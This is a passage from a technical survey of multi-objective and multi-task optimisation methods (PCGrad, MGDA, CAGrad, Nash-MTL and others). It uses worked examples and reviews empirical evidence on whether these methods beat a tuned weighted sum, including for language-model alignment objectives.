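Applied to the averages, the Tchebycheff function prefers the coin flip. Applied to each response, it prefers C.

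Whether an average is appropriate depends on the objective. It is often fine for length, because the computing bill depends on the total number of tokens, so long and short answers can offset each other. It is much less convincing for harmlessness, since refusing one user doesn't undo a dangerous answer to another. A randomised policy may also be hard to explain. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives the example of healthcare, where such a policy would assign treatments by chance to patients in the same condition, and asks how one would explain that to practitioners.

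The two also require different training. To maximise a utility of averages, the developer has to adjust the weights as the averages change, and the best policy may need randomness. Luo and Pappas show that with $K$ objectives, a mixture of at most $K$ deterministic policies is enough, provided the utility improves whenever any objective does. To maximise expected utility, the developer replaces the reward with $u(r_1(y), \dots, r_m(y))$ and trains as usual. The expected reward is then linear in the policy again, so randomness can't improve on always giving the single best response.

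*DPRM* (2026), a method for generative models in scientific applications, works on individual samples in this way. It can use a weighted sum of each sample's scores when strength on one property may make up for weakness on another, or a smooth Tchebycheff reward when every property must stay competitive. In the household chemicals example, setting each response's reward to minus its Tchebycheff shortfall, with $\beta = 0.1$ and the same reference model as before, raises the probability of C from 15.5% to 78.7%.

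This approach needs more from the reward models than a weighted sum does. Bradley–Terry training depends only on reward differences, so adding 0.5 to the helpfulness reward of all three responses fits the human judgements equally well. It also leaves the policy from a weighted sum unchanged, because every response gains the same amount. But if the ideal point stays at (1, 1), B's largest weighted shortfall drops to 0.25 while C's stays at 0.3, so the Tchebycheff reward now favours B, the refusal.

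## Conflicting gradients and the methods that resolve them

A developer who trains on a weighted sum of the objectives fixes the weights in advance. Many MTL algorithms instead compute each objective's gradient at every step and combine them into one update, mainly to deal with gradient conflict. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) brought the idea to wide attention.

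### What conflict at a point means

Two gradients conflict if their inner product is negative, meaning the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. A training step changes the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta d$, where $d$ is the update and $\eta$ is the step size. If the step is small, loss $i$ falls by about $\eta \langle g_i, d \rangle$, where $g_i$ is the gradient of that loss. The inner product $\langle g_i, d \rangle$ is therefore the rate at which the update improves objective $i$, and a negative value means the objective gets worse.

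Suppose a model has two parameters, $x$ and $y$, and the gradients at the current point are

$$g_1 = (4, 0), \qquad g_2 = (-1, 1).$$

The two gradients have an inner product of −4 and an angle of 135 degrees between them, so they conflict. An update using their average, (1.5, 0.5), improves objective 1 at a rate of 6 and worsens objective 2 at a rate of 1.

This doesn't show that the objectives have to be traded off. Consider two pairs of losses, one compatible and one competing:

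$$\text{compatible:}\quad L_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}x^2, \qquad L_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(y - x)^2$$

$$\text{competing:}\quad L_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}x^2, \qquad L_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(x - 5)^2 + (y - 4)^2\big]$$

At the point (4, 5), both pairs of losses have the same gradients, $g_1$ and $g_2$. The compatible losses are both zero at (0, 0), so there is nothing to trade off. The competing losses have no shared optimum, because $L_1$ is lowest where $x = 0$ and $L_2$ is lowest at (5, 4). Their Pareto optimal points form the line segment from (0, 4) to (5, 4). An algorithm that uses only the two gradients at (4, 5) can't distinguish the compatible pair from the competing pair.

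Ordinary gradient descent on the average of the compatible losses overcomes the conflict without any special method. With a step size of 1, the loss on objective 2 rises from 0.5 to 2, falls to 0.78, 0.63 and 0.38, and then tends to zero.

Agreement between gradients does not prove that the objectives are compatible either. The losses $(\theta - 1)^2$ and $(\theta + 1)^2$ from the first section have different optima, but both slopes are positive at $\theta = 2$. If two gradients are both non-zero, some small step improves both objectives unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

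Whether the average does harm also depends on the sizes of the gradients. If $g_2$ and the 135-degree angle stay the same but $g_1$ is $(a, 0)$, the average improves both objectives whenever $a$ is between 1 and 2. In the example, $a$ is 4, so the average worsens objective 2. A later section covers methods, such as GradNorm, that adjust only these sizes.

Gradients also conflict within a single task. Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning*, compared gradients in computer vision models and found that conflicts between different examples of one task can be more pronounced than conflicts between tasks. Gradient size, however, did distinguish the tasks. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) reports that the presence of conflict did not correlate well with the trained models' performance. A high count of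 conflicting gradients is therefore weak evidence of a problem.

### The "tragic triad"

Yu and colleagues argue that gradient conflict does harm in combination with a large difference in gradient size and high positive curvature, meaning that the loss bends upwards sharply along the update. They call this combination the "tragic triad". The larger gradient dominates the average, and the curvature makes the loss after the step higher than a linear estimate based on the gradients.

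The compatible losses show the effect of curvature. With a step size of 1, the average update moves the parameters from (4, 5) to (2.5, 4.5). Based on the gradients alone, $L_1$ should fall by 6 and $L_2$ should rise by 1. $L_1$ actually falls by 4.875 and $L_2$ rises by 1.5, so both results are worse than predicted. With a very small step, the predictions would be nearly exact.

Yu and colleagues illustrate the full problem with two losses shaped like deep, curved valleys, whose shared optima lie where the valleys meet. Adam, a widely used optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, stalled on the way there at a point where all three conditions held. However, this kind of failure may depend on the learning rate. On a modified version of the problem, Adam with equal weights on the losses had got stuck from some starting points at a learning rate of 0.001. When Elich and colleagues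 used a rate of 0.1, it reached the optimum from every starting point they tried, within 709 steps.

### PCGrad: projecting gradients

PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients", is the method that Yu and colleagues propose. If $g_i$ and $g_j$ conflict, it removes from $g_i$ the component that points against $g_j$:

$$g_i \leftarrow g_i - \frac{\langle g_i, g_j \rangle}{\|g_j\|^2}\, g_j.$$

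The corrected gradient is at right angles to $g_j$, so following it leaves objective $j$ unchanged to first order. PCGrad corrects $g_j$ in the same way, using the original $g_i$, and then combines the corrected gradients. If the gradients don't conflict, it doesn't change them.

In the example, $\langle g_1, g_2 \rangle = -4$, $\|g_1\|^2 = 16$ and $\|g_2\|^2 = 2$. The corrected gradients are

$$(4, 0) + 2\,(-1, 1) = (2, 2), \qquad (-1, 1) + \tfrac{1}{4}(4, 0) = (0, 1).$$

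Their average is (1, 1.5), which improves objective 1 at a rate of 4 and objective 2 at a rate of 0.5.

Yu and colleagues prove that, for two convex losses and a small enough step size, PCGrad converges either to the minimum of the summed loss or to a point where the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. At such a point both corrected gradients are zero, so PCGrad stops even if the summed loss is not at its minimum.

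"Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning" also gives sufficient but not necessary conditions for one PCGrad step to lower the summed loss at least as much as one ordinary step. These conditions correspond to the triad plus a large enough step size. They cannot all hold in the example, because the curvature along the update would have to be at least 1.3 times the maximum that the proof allows. PCGrad can still lower the summed loss more than the ordinary update on the compatible losses, depending on the step size. With a step size of 0.1, the ordinary update lowers the summed loss from 8.5 to 8.02, and PCGrad lowers it to 8.06. The two are equal at a step size of 0.5. With a step size of 1, PCGrad lowers it to 4.63 and the ordinary update only to 5.13.

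With three or more objectives, PCGrad corrects each gradient against the others in random order, and correcting for one conflict can bring back another. Quinton and Rey point out in *Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) that PCGrad's updates are free of conflict only for up to two objectives. For example, if the gradients are (−10, −10, 20), (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 1, 0), PCGrad's update worsens either objective 2 or objective 3, depending on the order. Quinton and Rey's method, UPGrad, projects each gradient onto the set of updates that worsen no objective and averages the results. For two objectives, UPGrad gives the same update as PCGrad.

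### MGDA: improving the worst-off objective

MGDA, which Sener and Koltun brought to deep learning, looks for the update whose smallest improvement across objectives is as large as possible:

$$\max_d\ \min_i\ \langle g_i, d \rangle - \tfrac{1}{2}\|d\|^2.$$

Without the second term, doubling an update that improved everything would always double the score. For a network with millions of parameters, searching over $d$ directly is impractical. But the same update is the shortest weighted average of the gradients, so the search only has to cover one weight per objective:

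$$d = \sum_i \lambda_i g_i, \qquad \lambda = \arg\min_{\lambda_i \ge 0,\ \sum_i \lambda_i = 1} \Big\| \sum_i \lambda_i g_i \Big\|^2.$$

For two objectives, the weight on $g_1$ has a closed form, which MGDA clips to lie between 0 and 1:

$$\lambda_1 = \frac{\langle g_2 - g_1,\, g_2 \rangle}{\|g_1 - g_2\|^2} = \frac{\langle (-5, 1), (-1, 1) \rangle}{26} = \frac{3}{13}.$$

The update is $\tfrac{3}{13}(4, 0) + \tfrac{10}{13}(-1, 1) = (\tfrac{2}{13}, \tfrac{10}{13})$. It improves both objectives at the same rate, 8/13, or about 0.62.

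The guarantee follows from the geometry, as Chen (2026), in *Improved Convergence Rates for Stochastic Multi-Gradient Descent which Close the Gap*, shows in a short proof. Because $d$ is the shortest weighted average, moving from $d$ towards any $g_i$ cannot make it shorter at first. This means that $\langle d, g_i - d \rangle \ge 0$, or

$$\langle g_i, d \rangle \ge \|d\|^2 \quad \text{for every } i.$$

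So either $d$ is zero and the point is Pareto stationary, or a small enough step improves every objective. The inequality holds with equality for every objective with a positive weight, so the two rates in the example are equal.

Improving all losses equally can be a serious limitation. On the compatible losses, starting from (4, 5) and taking very small steps, MGDA lowers $L_1$ and $L_2$ by equal amounts. But $L_2$ starts at 0.5 and cannot go below zero, so MGDA stops near (3.87, 3.87), where $L_2$ is 0 and $L_1$ has fallen only from 8 to 7.5, although both losses could be zero. Quinton and Rey trace this to MGDA's update, which shrinks to zero when any one gradient does. A point where one gradient is zero is always Pareto stationary, but this one is not Pareto optimal. This can happen even though both losses are convex, because each is flat in one direction.

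MGDA also depends on the units of each loss. If objective 1's loss were multiplied by ten, $g_1$ would be (40, 0) and its weight would drop from 0.23 to 0.025. Objective 1 would then improve at a rate of 0.095 in its original units, instead of 0.62.

### CAGrad: staying near the average

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, start from the observation that MGDA and PCGrad lose sight of the average loss, which is usually what the developer wanted to minimise. Their method, CAGrad, also maximises the smallest improvement, but only among updates close to the average gradient $g_0$:

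$$\max_d\ \min_i\ \langle g_i, d \rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|d - g_0\| \le c\,\|g_0\|.$$

The constant $c$ sets how far the update may move from the average. Again the computation reduces to finding one weight per objective. With $g_w = \sum_i w_i g_i$, CAGrad picks the non-negative weights, summing to one, that minimise $\langle g_w, g_0 \rangle + c\,\|g_0\|\,\|g_w\|$. The update is then

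$$d = g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\, \frac{g_w}{\|g_w\|}.$$

In the example, objective 2 is the one that the average harms, so for any $c$ below about 1.04 all the weight goes on $g_2$. The update is

$$d = (1.5 - 1.118c,\ 0.5 + 1.118c).$$

At $c = 0$ the update $d$ is the plain average of the gradients. As $c$ grows, $d$ turns towards $g_2$. CAGrad still worsens objective 2 slightly at $c = 0.4$, and stops worsening it at $c \approx 0.447$. At $c \approx 1.04$ both objectives improve equally and $d$ points in MGDA's direction. Larger values of $c$ only make the update longer.

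Liu and colleagues restrict $c$ to values below 1 because this guarantees progress on the average loss. Squaring the constraint and rearranging gives

$$2\langle g_0, d \rangle \ge \|d\|^2 + (1 - c^2)\,\|g_0\|^2,$$

which is positive unless $g_0$ is zero. A small enough step therefore always lowers the average loss, and CAGrad converges to a stationary point of it. The price of a large $c$ is speed: the bound on the number of steps grows in proportion to $1/(1 - c^2)$, which is 1.33 at $c = 0.5$ and 5.26 at $c = 0.9$. The theorem doesn't guarantee that every objective improves at every step, and it doesn't say which $c$ to use.

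### Nash-MTL: bargaining over the update

Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*, treat each objective as a player whose payoff is its rate of improvement, $\langle g_i, d \rangle$. If the players fail to agree, the parameters stay where they are. The economist John Nash showed that only one bargaining solution satisfies four conditions:

- No other agreement is at least as good for every player and better for one.
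- The order of the players makes no difference.
- Removing options that the players would not have chosen does not change the outcome.
- Changing the units of a player's payoff does not change the outcome.

This solution maximises the product of the payoffs, or equivalently the sum of their logarithms:

$$\max_{\|d\| \le \epsilon}\ \sum_i \log \langle g_i, d \rangle.$$

The gradient of this sum with respect to $d$ is $\sum_i g_i / \langle g_i, d \rangle$. At the optimum it must point in the same direction as $d$, since otherwise $d$ could rotate and increase the sum. Up to length, then, $d = \sum_i \alpha_i g_i$ with $\alpha_i = 1/\langle g_i, d \rangle$. If the columns of the matrix $G$ are the gradients, the weights solve

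$$G^\top G \alpha = 1/\alpha,$$

where $1/\alpha$ means the reciprocal of each entry. In general there is no closed form, so Nash-MTL approximates the solution through a sequence of convex problems.

In the example, the weights are about 0.46 and 1.31, and the update is about (0.54, 1.31). This update improves objective 1 at a rate of 2.16 and objective 2 at a rate of 0.77. An MGDA update of the same length would raise the rate for objective 2 by 45% but cut the rate for objective 1 by 49%. The average of these two percentage changes is negative, as it would be for any other update of that length, and in this sense the solution is fair.

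In Nash-MTL, multiplying $g_1$ by ten divides its weight by ten and leaves the update unchanged, so the method avoids MGDA's dependence on units. Navon and colleagues concede that this invariance to scale is the only one of Nash's conditions that isn't natural for multi-task learning, but they argue that it stops one large gradient from dominating. For two objectives, the update has the same direction as the sum of the two gradients after each is scaled to length 1.

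Nash-MTL's convergence proof assumes that the task gradients are linearly independent except at Pareto stationary points, which excludes cases such as two identical tasks. Under this assumption, a subsequence of the points it visits converges to a Pareto stationary point. If the losses are also convex, the whole sequence converges to a Pareto optimal point, but neither result determines which point the method reaches.

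### Why the user does not choose the trade-off

At a Pareto stationary point, some weights $\lambda_i$ make $\sum_i \lambda_i g_i = 0$. Taking the inner product with any update $d$ gives

$$\sum_i \lambda_i \langle g_i, d \rangle = 0.$$

If all the weights are positive, any update that improves one objective must worsen another. A method that only accepts updates that harm no objective therefore cannot move from the point, whether the compromise there is balanced or very lopsided. *Dual Cone Gradient Descent for Training Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2024) proves that, for two losses, the updates of MGDA, PCGrad and Nash-MTL harm neither objective.

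The table below gives each method's update for the example and the point where it ends up on the competing losses when started from (4, 5) with very small steps. The updates differ in length, so their directions are more informative than the absolute rates.

| Method | Update | Improvement rate, objective 1 | Improvement rate, objective 2 | End point on the competing losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
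| Average | (1.5, 0.5) | 6 | −1 | (2.5, 4) |
| CAGrad, $c = 0.5$ | (0.94, 1.06) | 3.76 | 0.12 | (2.5, 4) |
| PCGrad | (1, 1.5) | 4 | 0.5 | (3.69, 4) |
| Nash-MTL | (0.54, 1.31) | 2.16 | 0.77 | (3.79, 4) |
| MGDA | (0.15, 0.77) | 0.62 | 0.62 | (3.90, 4) |

All five end points are Pareto optimal, but PCGrad, Nash-MTL and MGDA stop at the first point they reach on the optimal segment, which depends on where they started. From (1, 5), MGDA would end at (0.9, 4), with losses of 0.41 and 8.41 on the two objectives, compared with 7.61 and 0.61 from the original start. When a neural network is trained from random parameters, the starting point does not reflect an intended preference between objectives.

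CAGrad with $c$ below 1 is the exception. After reaching the segment, it continues along it, worsening objective 2, until it minimises the average loss. This gives a definite trade-off, which the equal weights in $g_0$ in effect determine. Liu and colleagues note that $g_0$ could be the gradient of another objective the user specifies, but they leave this for future work.

Other methods can also incorporate preferences. *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (2023) gives each task in the Nash solution its own weight $p_i$, so that the update maximises $\sum_i p_i \log \langle g_i, d \rangle$. This changes the optimisation path by making some objectives improve faster than others, but the method still stops at any Pareto stationary point it reaches. Chen and colleagues conclude that methods of this kind are unsuitable when the user needs to control the position on the Pareto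 front. This is a basic objection for a developer who wants a particular balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, and it applies even if the optimiser works perfectly.

### What minibatch noise does to the guarantees

The guarantees so far assume exact gradients, but in practice training estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples. This causes no systematic error for a weighted sum, because the noisy updates average to the true update. It does cause systematic error for MGDA, because the weights depend non-linearly on the gradients.

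Suppose that $g_2$ is exact but the estimate of $g_1$ is (8, 0) half the time and (0, 0) otherwise, which is correct on average. When the estimate is (0, 0), MGDA's update is zero. When it is (8, 0), the update is about (0.10, 0.88). The mean update is (0.05, 0.44), compared with a true update of (0.15, 0.77), so the noise changes both its length and its direction. The guarantee that every objective improves also now applies only to the losses on the current batch.

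Fernnado, Shen and colleagues tested this in *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* (2022) by adding random noise to the gradients of a two-parameter problem. Stochastic MGDA, PCGrad and CAGrad each failed to reach the Pareto front from some of the three starting points. Their remedy, MoCo, keeps a running estimate of each gradient:

$$y_i \leftarrow y_i - \gamma\,(y_i - h_i),$$

where $h_i$ is the latest noisy gradient and $\gamma$ sets how fast the estimate changes. MoCo calculates the weights from these smoother estimates, and it reached the front from all three starting points. A toy problem shows that the bias can matter, but not how much it matters in a large network.

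Another remedy is to increase the batch size during training, which reduces the noise. Chen proves that if the batch size grows in proportion to the number of steps, the expected squared length of the exact MGDA update falls roughly as $1/T$ after $T$ steps. The best previous bound for this schedule was roughly $1/T^{1/4}$. (ChatGPT produced the initial proof strategy, which Chen then checked and reorganised.) For a version of MoCo with a constant batch size, Chen obtains a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$.

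The growing batch has a faster bound per step, but it uses far more data. If the batch size equals the step number, 1,000 steps take about 500,000 examples. Measured by the number of examples $N$, both bounds are roughly $1/\sqrt{N}$. The theorem for growing batches also applies only to a step picked at random from the run, not to the final parameters, which a developer would normally keep.

Yu and colleagues point out that noise makes PCGrad unlikely to stop completely at a bad point, because two noisy gradients are unlikely to be exactly opposite. But if noise keeps the parameters moving, the theory gives even less indication of which trade-off they will reach.

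### The cost of separate gradients

With a weighted sum, each step needs one backward pass, the computation that works back through the network to find the gradient. The four methods generally need a separate gradient, and so a separate backward pass, for each objective. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass and four objectives apply to the same examples, a step takes about three times as much computation as with a weighted sum. Storing the gradients also takes a lot of memory. For a model with 7 billion parameters, at two bytes per number, four gradients take up 56 gigabytes.

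Computing a separate gradient for each task adds less computation when each example belongs to only one task. If a batch of code and mathematics is split by task, each example still needs only one backward pass. But each task's gradient must be stored separately, and the smaller groups may use the hardware less efficiently.

Navon and colleagues timed several methods on ten simulated robot tasks. Ordinary training took 7.3 seconds per episode, PCGrad 9.7, CAGrad 20.9 and Nash-MTL 40.7. Updating Nash-MTL's task weights once every 100 steps cut its time to 7.9 seconds, but its success rate fell from 91% to 87%.

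There are several other ways to save time or memory:

- Sener and Koltun calculate MGDA's weights from gradients with respect to the shared representation instead of the shared parameters, which takes a single backward pass. This requires a network with a shared part that feeds into separate task-specific parts. Navon and colleagues found that the same shortcut badly damaged Nash-MTL's results.
- Liu and colleagues sample some of the tasks at each step and treat the rest as a group. CAGrad's convergence guarantee still holds.
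- *FAMO* (2023) adjusts the weights according to how the losses have just changed, which avoids computing the separate gradients. It balances relative rather than absolute improvement.
- Quinton and Rey use the fact that many of these methods need only the inner products between gradients to find the weights. For $m$ objectives and $n$ parameters, this reduces memory from the order of $mn$ to $n + m^2$.

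These shortcuts make the methods more practical for large models, but the methods may not always be needed. *PiKE* (2025) reports that gradients rarely conflict in large-scale language model training, though this finding applies more to pretraining than to the alignment objectives discussed later.

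## Whether specialised multi-task optimisers beat a tuned weighted sum

Papers that introduce a specialised multi-task optimiser, such as MGDA, PCGrad or CAGrad, typically report that it outperforms the plain sum of the losses. This doesn't show that the optimiser can achieve anything a tuned weighted sum can't, because it may only have reached a different point on the same Pareto front, which the developer could also have reached by choosing different fixed weights. The optimiser is worth using only if it reaches results beyond that front or finds a good point on it with less compute than a search over weights.

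### The translation experiments

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, compared specialised optimisers with a tuned weighted sum on machine translation. They trained models to translate English into both French and Chinese, using 41 million French examples and 26 million Chinese ones. They kept the models to 120 million parameters so that the two languages would compete for capacity, giving the optimisers a conflict to resolve. To trace the Pareto front, they trained 54 models, varying the share of French examples from 10% to 90% and trying six learning rates for each share.

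They then trained models with MGDA, PCGrad, GradNorm, IMTL and random weighting. GradNorm balances the sizes of the gradients, IMTL picks an update at the same angle to every task's gradient, and random weighting draws new weights at each step. All five produced models on the same front as the fixed weights, even random weighting, which uses no information about the gradients. In most runs the optimisers' task weights hardly changed during training, so the optimisers were in effect minimising a fixed weighted sum.

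The results were similar for French and German but different for French and Romanian, because Romanian had only 610,000 examples, about one for every 67 in French. On the training data there was still a Pareto front, and the optimisers' results lay on it. On the test data there was no trade-off, and fixed weights of roughly 0.3 and 0.7 gave the best results for both languages. The optimisers had ended up with nearly equal weights and generalised significantly worse.

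MGDA also slowed training because it needs separate gradients. The base model ran at 11.52 steps a second with a weighted sum and 4.81 with MGDA. A model with four times as many layers, trained on a weighted sum, ran at 5.48 steps a second and improved the whole front. For about the same computing time, a deeper model therefore did better than MGDA.

### How a sparse search creates a gain

Xin and colleagues suspect that many published gains come from poorly tuned baselines. Researchers often try only a few widely spaced learning rates, such as 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and the best rate may lie between them. To measure the effect, Xin and colleagues simulated nine such searches, multiplying the three rates by each whole number from 1 to 9, and recorded the best result from each. The standard deviation of these results was 6 to 7 times that of repeated runs with different random seeds.

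Suppose that changing the seed moves a model's error by a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The choice of grid then adds a standard deviation of about 0.65 points. If two methods have different best learning rates, a grid can suit one and not the other, which gives the difference between their errors a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. A gain of 0.5 points would look very secure when compared only with the variation between seeds, but it could easily come from the choice of grid.

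Published results on CelebA, a set of face photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes, suggest that this is a real problem. Sener and Koltun reported an average error of 8.25% for MGDA and 9.62% for a weighted sum. The paper that introduced GradDrop, an optimiser that randomly masks gradient entries whose signs conflict, reported 10.82% for MGDA and 8.71% for a weighted sum. Xin and colleagues got 9.53% for MGDA and 9.23% for a weighted sum. The weighted sum's error fell to 8.73% when they measured it on the validation data, which they had used to choose when to stop training. This half-point drop is larger than many of the differences between methods.

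The ranking of the optimisers also depends on how much each task counts in the evaluation. In the French and Chinese experiment, MGDA did better than PCGrad and GradNorm when French counted for 90% of the score, but worse when the languages counted equally. None of the three beat the best fixed weights under any weighting of the score.

### Regularisation as an explanation

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, used an even simpler baseline, the unweighted sum of the losses. They added standard regularisation to reduce overfitting, namely a penalty on large parameters, dropout (which switches off random units during training) and early stopping. On three image benchmarks, no specialised multi-task optimiser consistently beat this baseline.

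Kurin and colleagues also tested reinforcement learning on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot tasks on which earlier papers had found PCGrad better than the plain sum. They normalised the rewards, stored more past experience for training and penalised large parameters in the policy network. The plain sum then performed on par with the optimisers on ten tasks. On 50 tasks, PCGrad's average was slightly higher, but not significantly. A 50-task run took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with each of PCGrad, MGDA and GradDrop.

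Kurin and colleagues argue that the optimisers partly work as regularisers. MGDA can stop while the summed loss could still fall, which resembles early stopping. With more than two tasks, PCGrad corrects gradients in a random order, which in effect reweights the losses at random, and this noise may steer training towards solutions that generalise better. Without explicit regularisation on CelebA, the optimisers delayed overfitting much as a penalty on large parameters did, and training on the plain sum matched them when stopped earlier. A version of GradDrop that ignored the signs of the gradients also gave nearly the same results as the original, so its benefit probably didn't come from resolving conflicts between gradients.

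Kurin and colleagues offer regularisation only as a partial explanation, and the Romanian results count somewhat against it. The main difficulty there was overfitting on the language with little data, yet the optimisers did worse than well-chosen fixed weights. The optimisers may regularise, but not necessarily by the right amount or on the task that needs it.

The two groups also disagree about equal weights. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, the loss for labelling pixels is about ten times the loss for estimating depth. Xin and colleagues found that most of the best models were trained with a weight below 0.2 on the labelling loss, whereas Kurin and colleagues found equal weights competitive. But Kurin and colleagues picked the best checkpoint separately for each metric, so their good scores on the two tasks may come from different stages of training. Xin and colleagues' result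 is therefore probably the better guide for a developer who has to release one model.

### Model size, interference and gradient conflict

Tasks interfere when training on one makes a model worse at another. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* compares joint training with separate networks of the same size, across several widths and depths and on datasets of up to about 410,000 images. As the networks grew, joint training generally did better relative to separate training, and for photographs paired with sketches it went from harmful to helpful. This is what we'd expect if tasks interfere because they compete for limited capacity.

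Gradient conflict followed a different pattern. Network size had little effect on the share of gradient pairs that conflicted, but the learning rate had a large effect. As mentioned earlier, conflict correlated poorly with performance, except that very frequent conflict, mostly early in training, tended to accompany poor results. On CelebA, conflicts became more common towards the end of training while the loss kept falling. Removing conflict at every step may therefore take a lot of computation and do little to reduce interference.

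These results are correlational, but Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) also tried an intervention in *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?* They trained very small transformers, mostly with 3.2 million parameters, to answer questions about coloured grids and to generate grids from descriptions. The average score on the two tasks was 0.814 for the plain sum, 0.818 for CAGrad and 0.820 for PCGrad. These differences are well within the seed-to-seed spread of 0.037. MGDA scored 0.694. Models trained with it mastered generation, which had a much smaller gradient, but their accuracy on the questions fell from 0.63 to 0.39.

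Jiang and colleagues intervened by removing a growing share of the overlap between the two gradients. Removing all of it changed the average score by only −0.002. But their measure of conflict, which averages the negative cosines across parts of the network, was just 0.005 before the intervention. With so little conflict to remove, the experiment provides little evidence about what would happen if two objectives opposed each other strongly.

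### The cost of finding good weights

The main defence of specialised optimisers is that a weighted sum has to be tuned. Xin and colleagues concede that their grid search takes too much compute for general use. In steps of 0.1, there are nine ways to choose positive weights that sum to 1 for two objectives, and 84 for four. Trying six learning rates for each of those 84 would take 504 runs. An optimiser needs its learning rate tuned as well, but six MGDA runs at the speeds above take only about as long as 14 runs with a weighted sum.

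Some ways of searching for weights take less compute. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* found that the ranking of the weights changed little with network size, so a developer could search on a small network and reuse the result. The paper also tests population-based training, which trains 12 networks in parallel and every few epochs replaces the worst with altered copies of the best. On six styles of image, the weights it found gave a small network 48.0% accuracy, compared with 46.8% for equal weights and 42.8% for both PCGrad and CAGrad (which were not designed for this setting). With a network four times as wide, the advantage over equal weights shrank from 1.2 percentage points to 0.4.

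Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025), in *AutoScale*, look for the weights within a single run. They first trained models with 19 sets of fixed weights and found that the better sets kept the tasks' weighted gradients similar in size. These sets also gave a low condition number, a measure that equals 1 when the weighted gradients have the same length and are at right angles. During the first 20% of training, AutoScale adjusts the weights every 50 steps to improve one such measure. It then fixes them at the average of the last ten updates for the rest of the run.

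The table gives the average percentage change in performance compared with separate single-task models, so higher is better. NuScenes is a large driving dataset, and the AutoScale row uses the condition number.

| Method | NuScenes | Cityscapes | NYUv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | −1.14 | −10.62 | −0.97 |
| Best of 20 searched weightings | +0.44 | +1.42 | +6.73 |
| AutoScale | +0.37 | +0.03 | +5.67 |
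| MGDA | −5.57 | −22.88 | −0.11 |
| PCGrad | −4.41 | −10.07 | +1.04 |
| Best of ten optimisers | −0.63 (IMTL) | +0.92 (FAMO) | +6.35 (FairGrad) |

Weights found by search performed best on all three datasets. AutoScale came close on NuScenes, where one run takes 156 hours and 20 runs would take 130 days. On the other two datasets, the best optimiser beat AutoScale, but it was a different optimiser on each, and a developer wouldn't know in advance which to pick.

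The searched weights may have an unfair advantage, because the best of 20 noisy results looks better than it is. If all 20 weightings were equally good and noise had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best would appear about 0.9 points above average. The best of ten optimisers benefits in the same way, but less. Results also vary between papers. Smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation was 8.54% better than single-task models on NYUv2 in Lin and colleagues' own experiments and only 0.29% better in Yang and colleagues' comparison, though the two setups may differ.

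Hu and colleagues showed theoretically that when tasks compete for capacity, parts of the Pareto front can be unreachable with any fixed weights. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* accepts this possibility but reports no sign of it in practice. The translation experiments are weak evidence on this point because each has only two tasks. With two tasks and one shared feature, Hu and colleagues' test always predicts that weighted sums reach the whole front, because flipping the sign of one vector removes the only possible negative inner product. A fair test would compare whole fronts, rather than averages, on at least three objectives.

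### Evidence from language models

In pretraining, the optimisers seem to have little gradient conflict to correct. In *PiKE*'s experiments, which trained models of up to a billion parameters on several languages or kinds of text, PCGrad performed about as well as mixing the data in equal shares. The cosine between the gradients of two languages seldom fell below −0.1, and at that value PCGrad changes a gradient by only 10% of its length.

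PiKE's own method changes the mixture during training instead of the gradients. It updates the weight of task $k$ by

$$w_k \leftarrow w_k \exp\!\Big(\zeta_1 \|\nabla L_k\|^2 - \frac{\zeta_2}{2b}\,\sigma_k^2\Big)$$

and rescales the weights to sum to one. Here $b$ is the batch size, $\sigma_k^2$ measures how noisy the task's gradient is, and the developer chooses $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$. A task thus gets more data when its gradient is large and less when it is noisy. On six kinds of English text, a 750-million-parameter model averaged 47.6% on four question-answering benchmarks, compared with 46.4% for equal shares and 46.5% for fixed weights derived from a smaller model. However, the model trained on equal shares was better at predicting held-out text. The comparison also has no fixed weights tuned at full size, so it doesn't show that changing weights beat well-tuned constant ones.

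The results for fine-tuning are mixed. *GRAIN* (2026) compares ordinary fine-tuning with PCGrad on four language models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. On medical questions and school mathematics, PCGrad raised the average accuracy over ten seeds in six of eight cases and lowered it in two. The changes ranged from a 6-point loss to a 24-point gain, which came where ordinary fine-tuning was very unstable, with a standard deviation of 19 points between seeds. But PCGrad was correcting conflicts between randomly formed groups rather than tasks, so the gains can't come from balancing tasks. An effect on stability or overfitting seems more likely.

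*Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (Rao and Rachuri, 2026) reports the experiment closest to alignment training. It applied DPO to a model that both generates images and answers questions about them. The gradients for the two tasks were nearly at right angles, so PCGrad removed almost nothing and gave nearly the same update as the plain sum. An automatic score of how well the generated images matched their descriptions differed by less than 0.2 across all the training methods.

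This work suggests that developers of large models should compare a specialised optimiser with a weighted sum whose weights and learning rates have been searched just as carefully. That comparison is needed at any model size. Tasks such as code and mathematics probably also interfere less in larger models, though this is less certain, and that would leave the optimisers less to gain.

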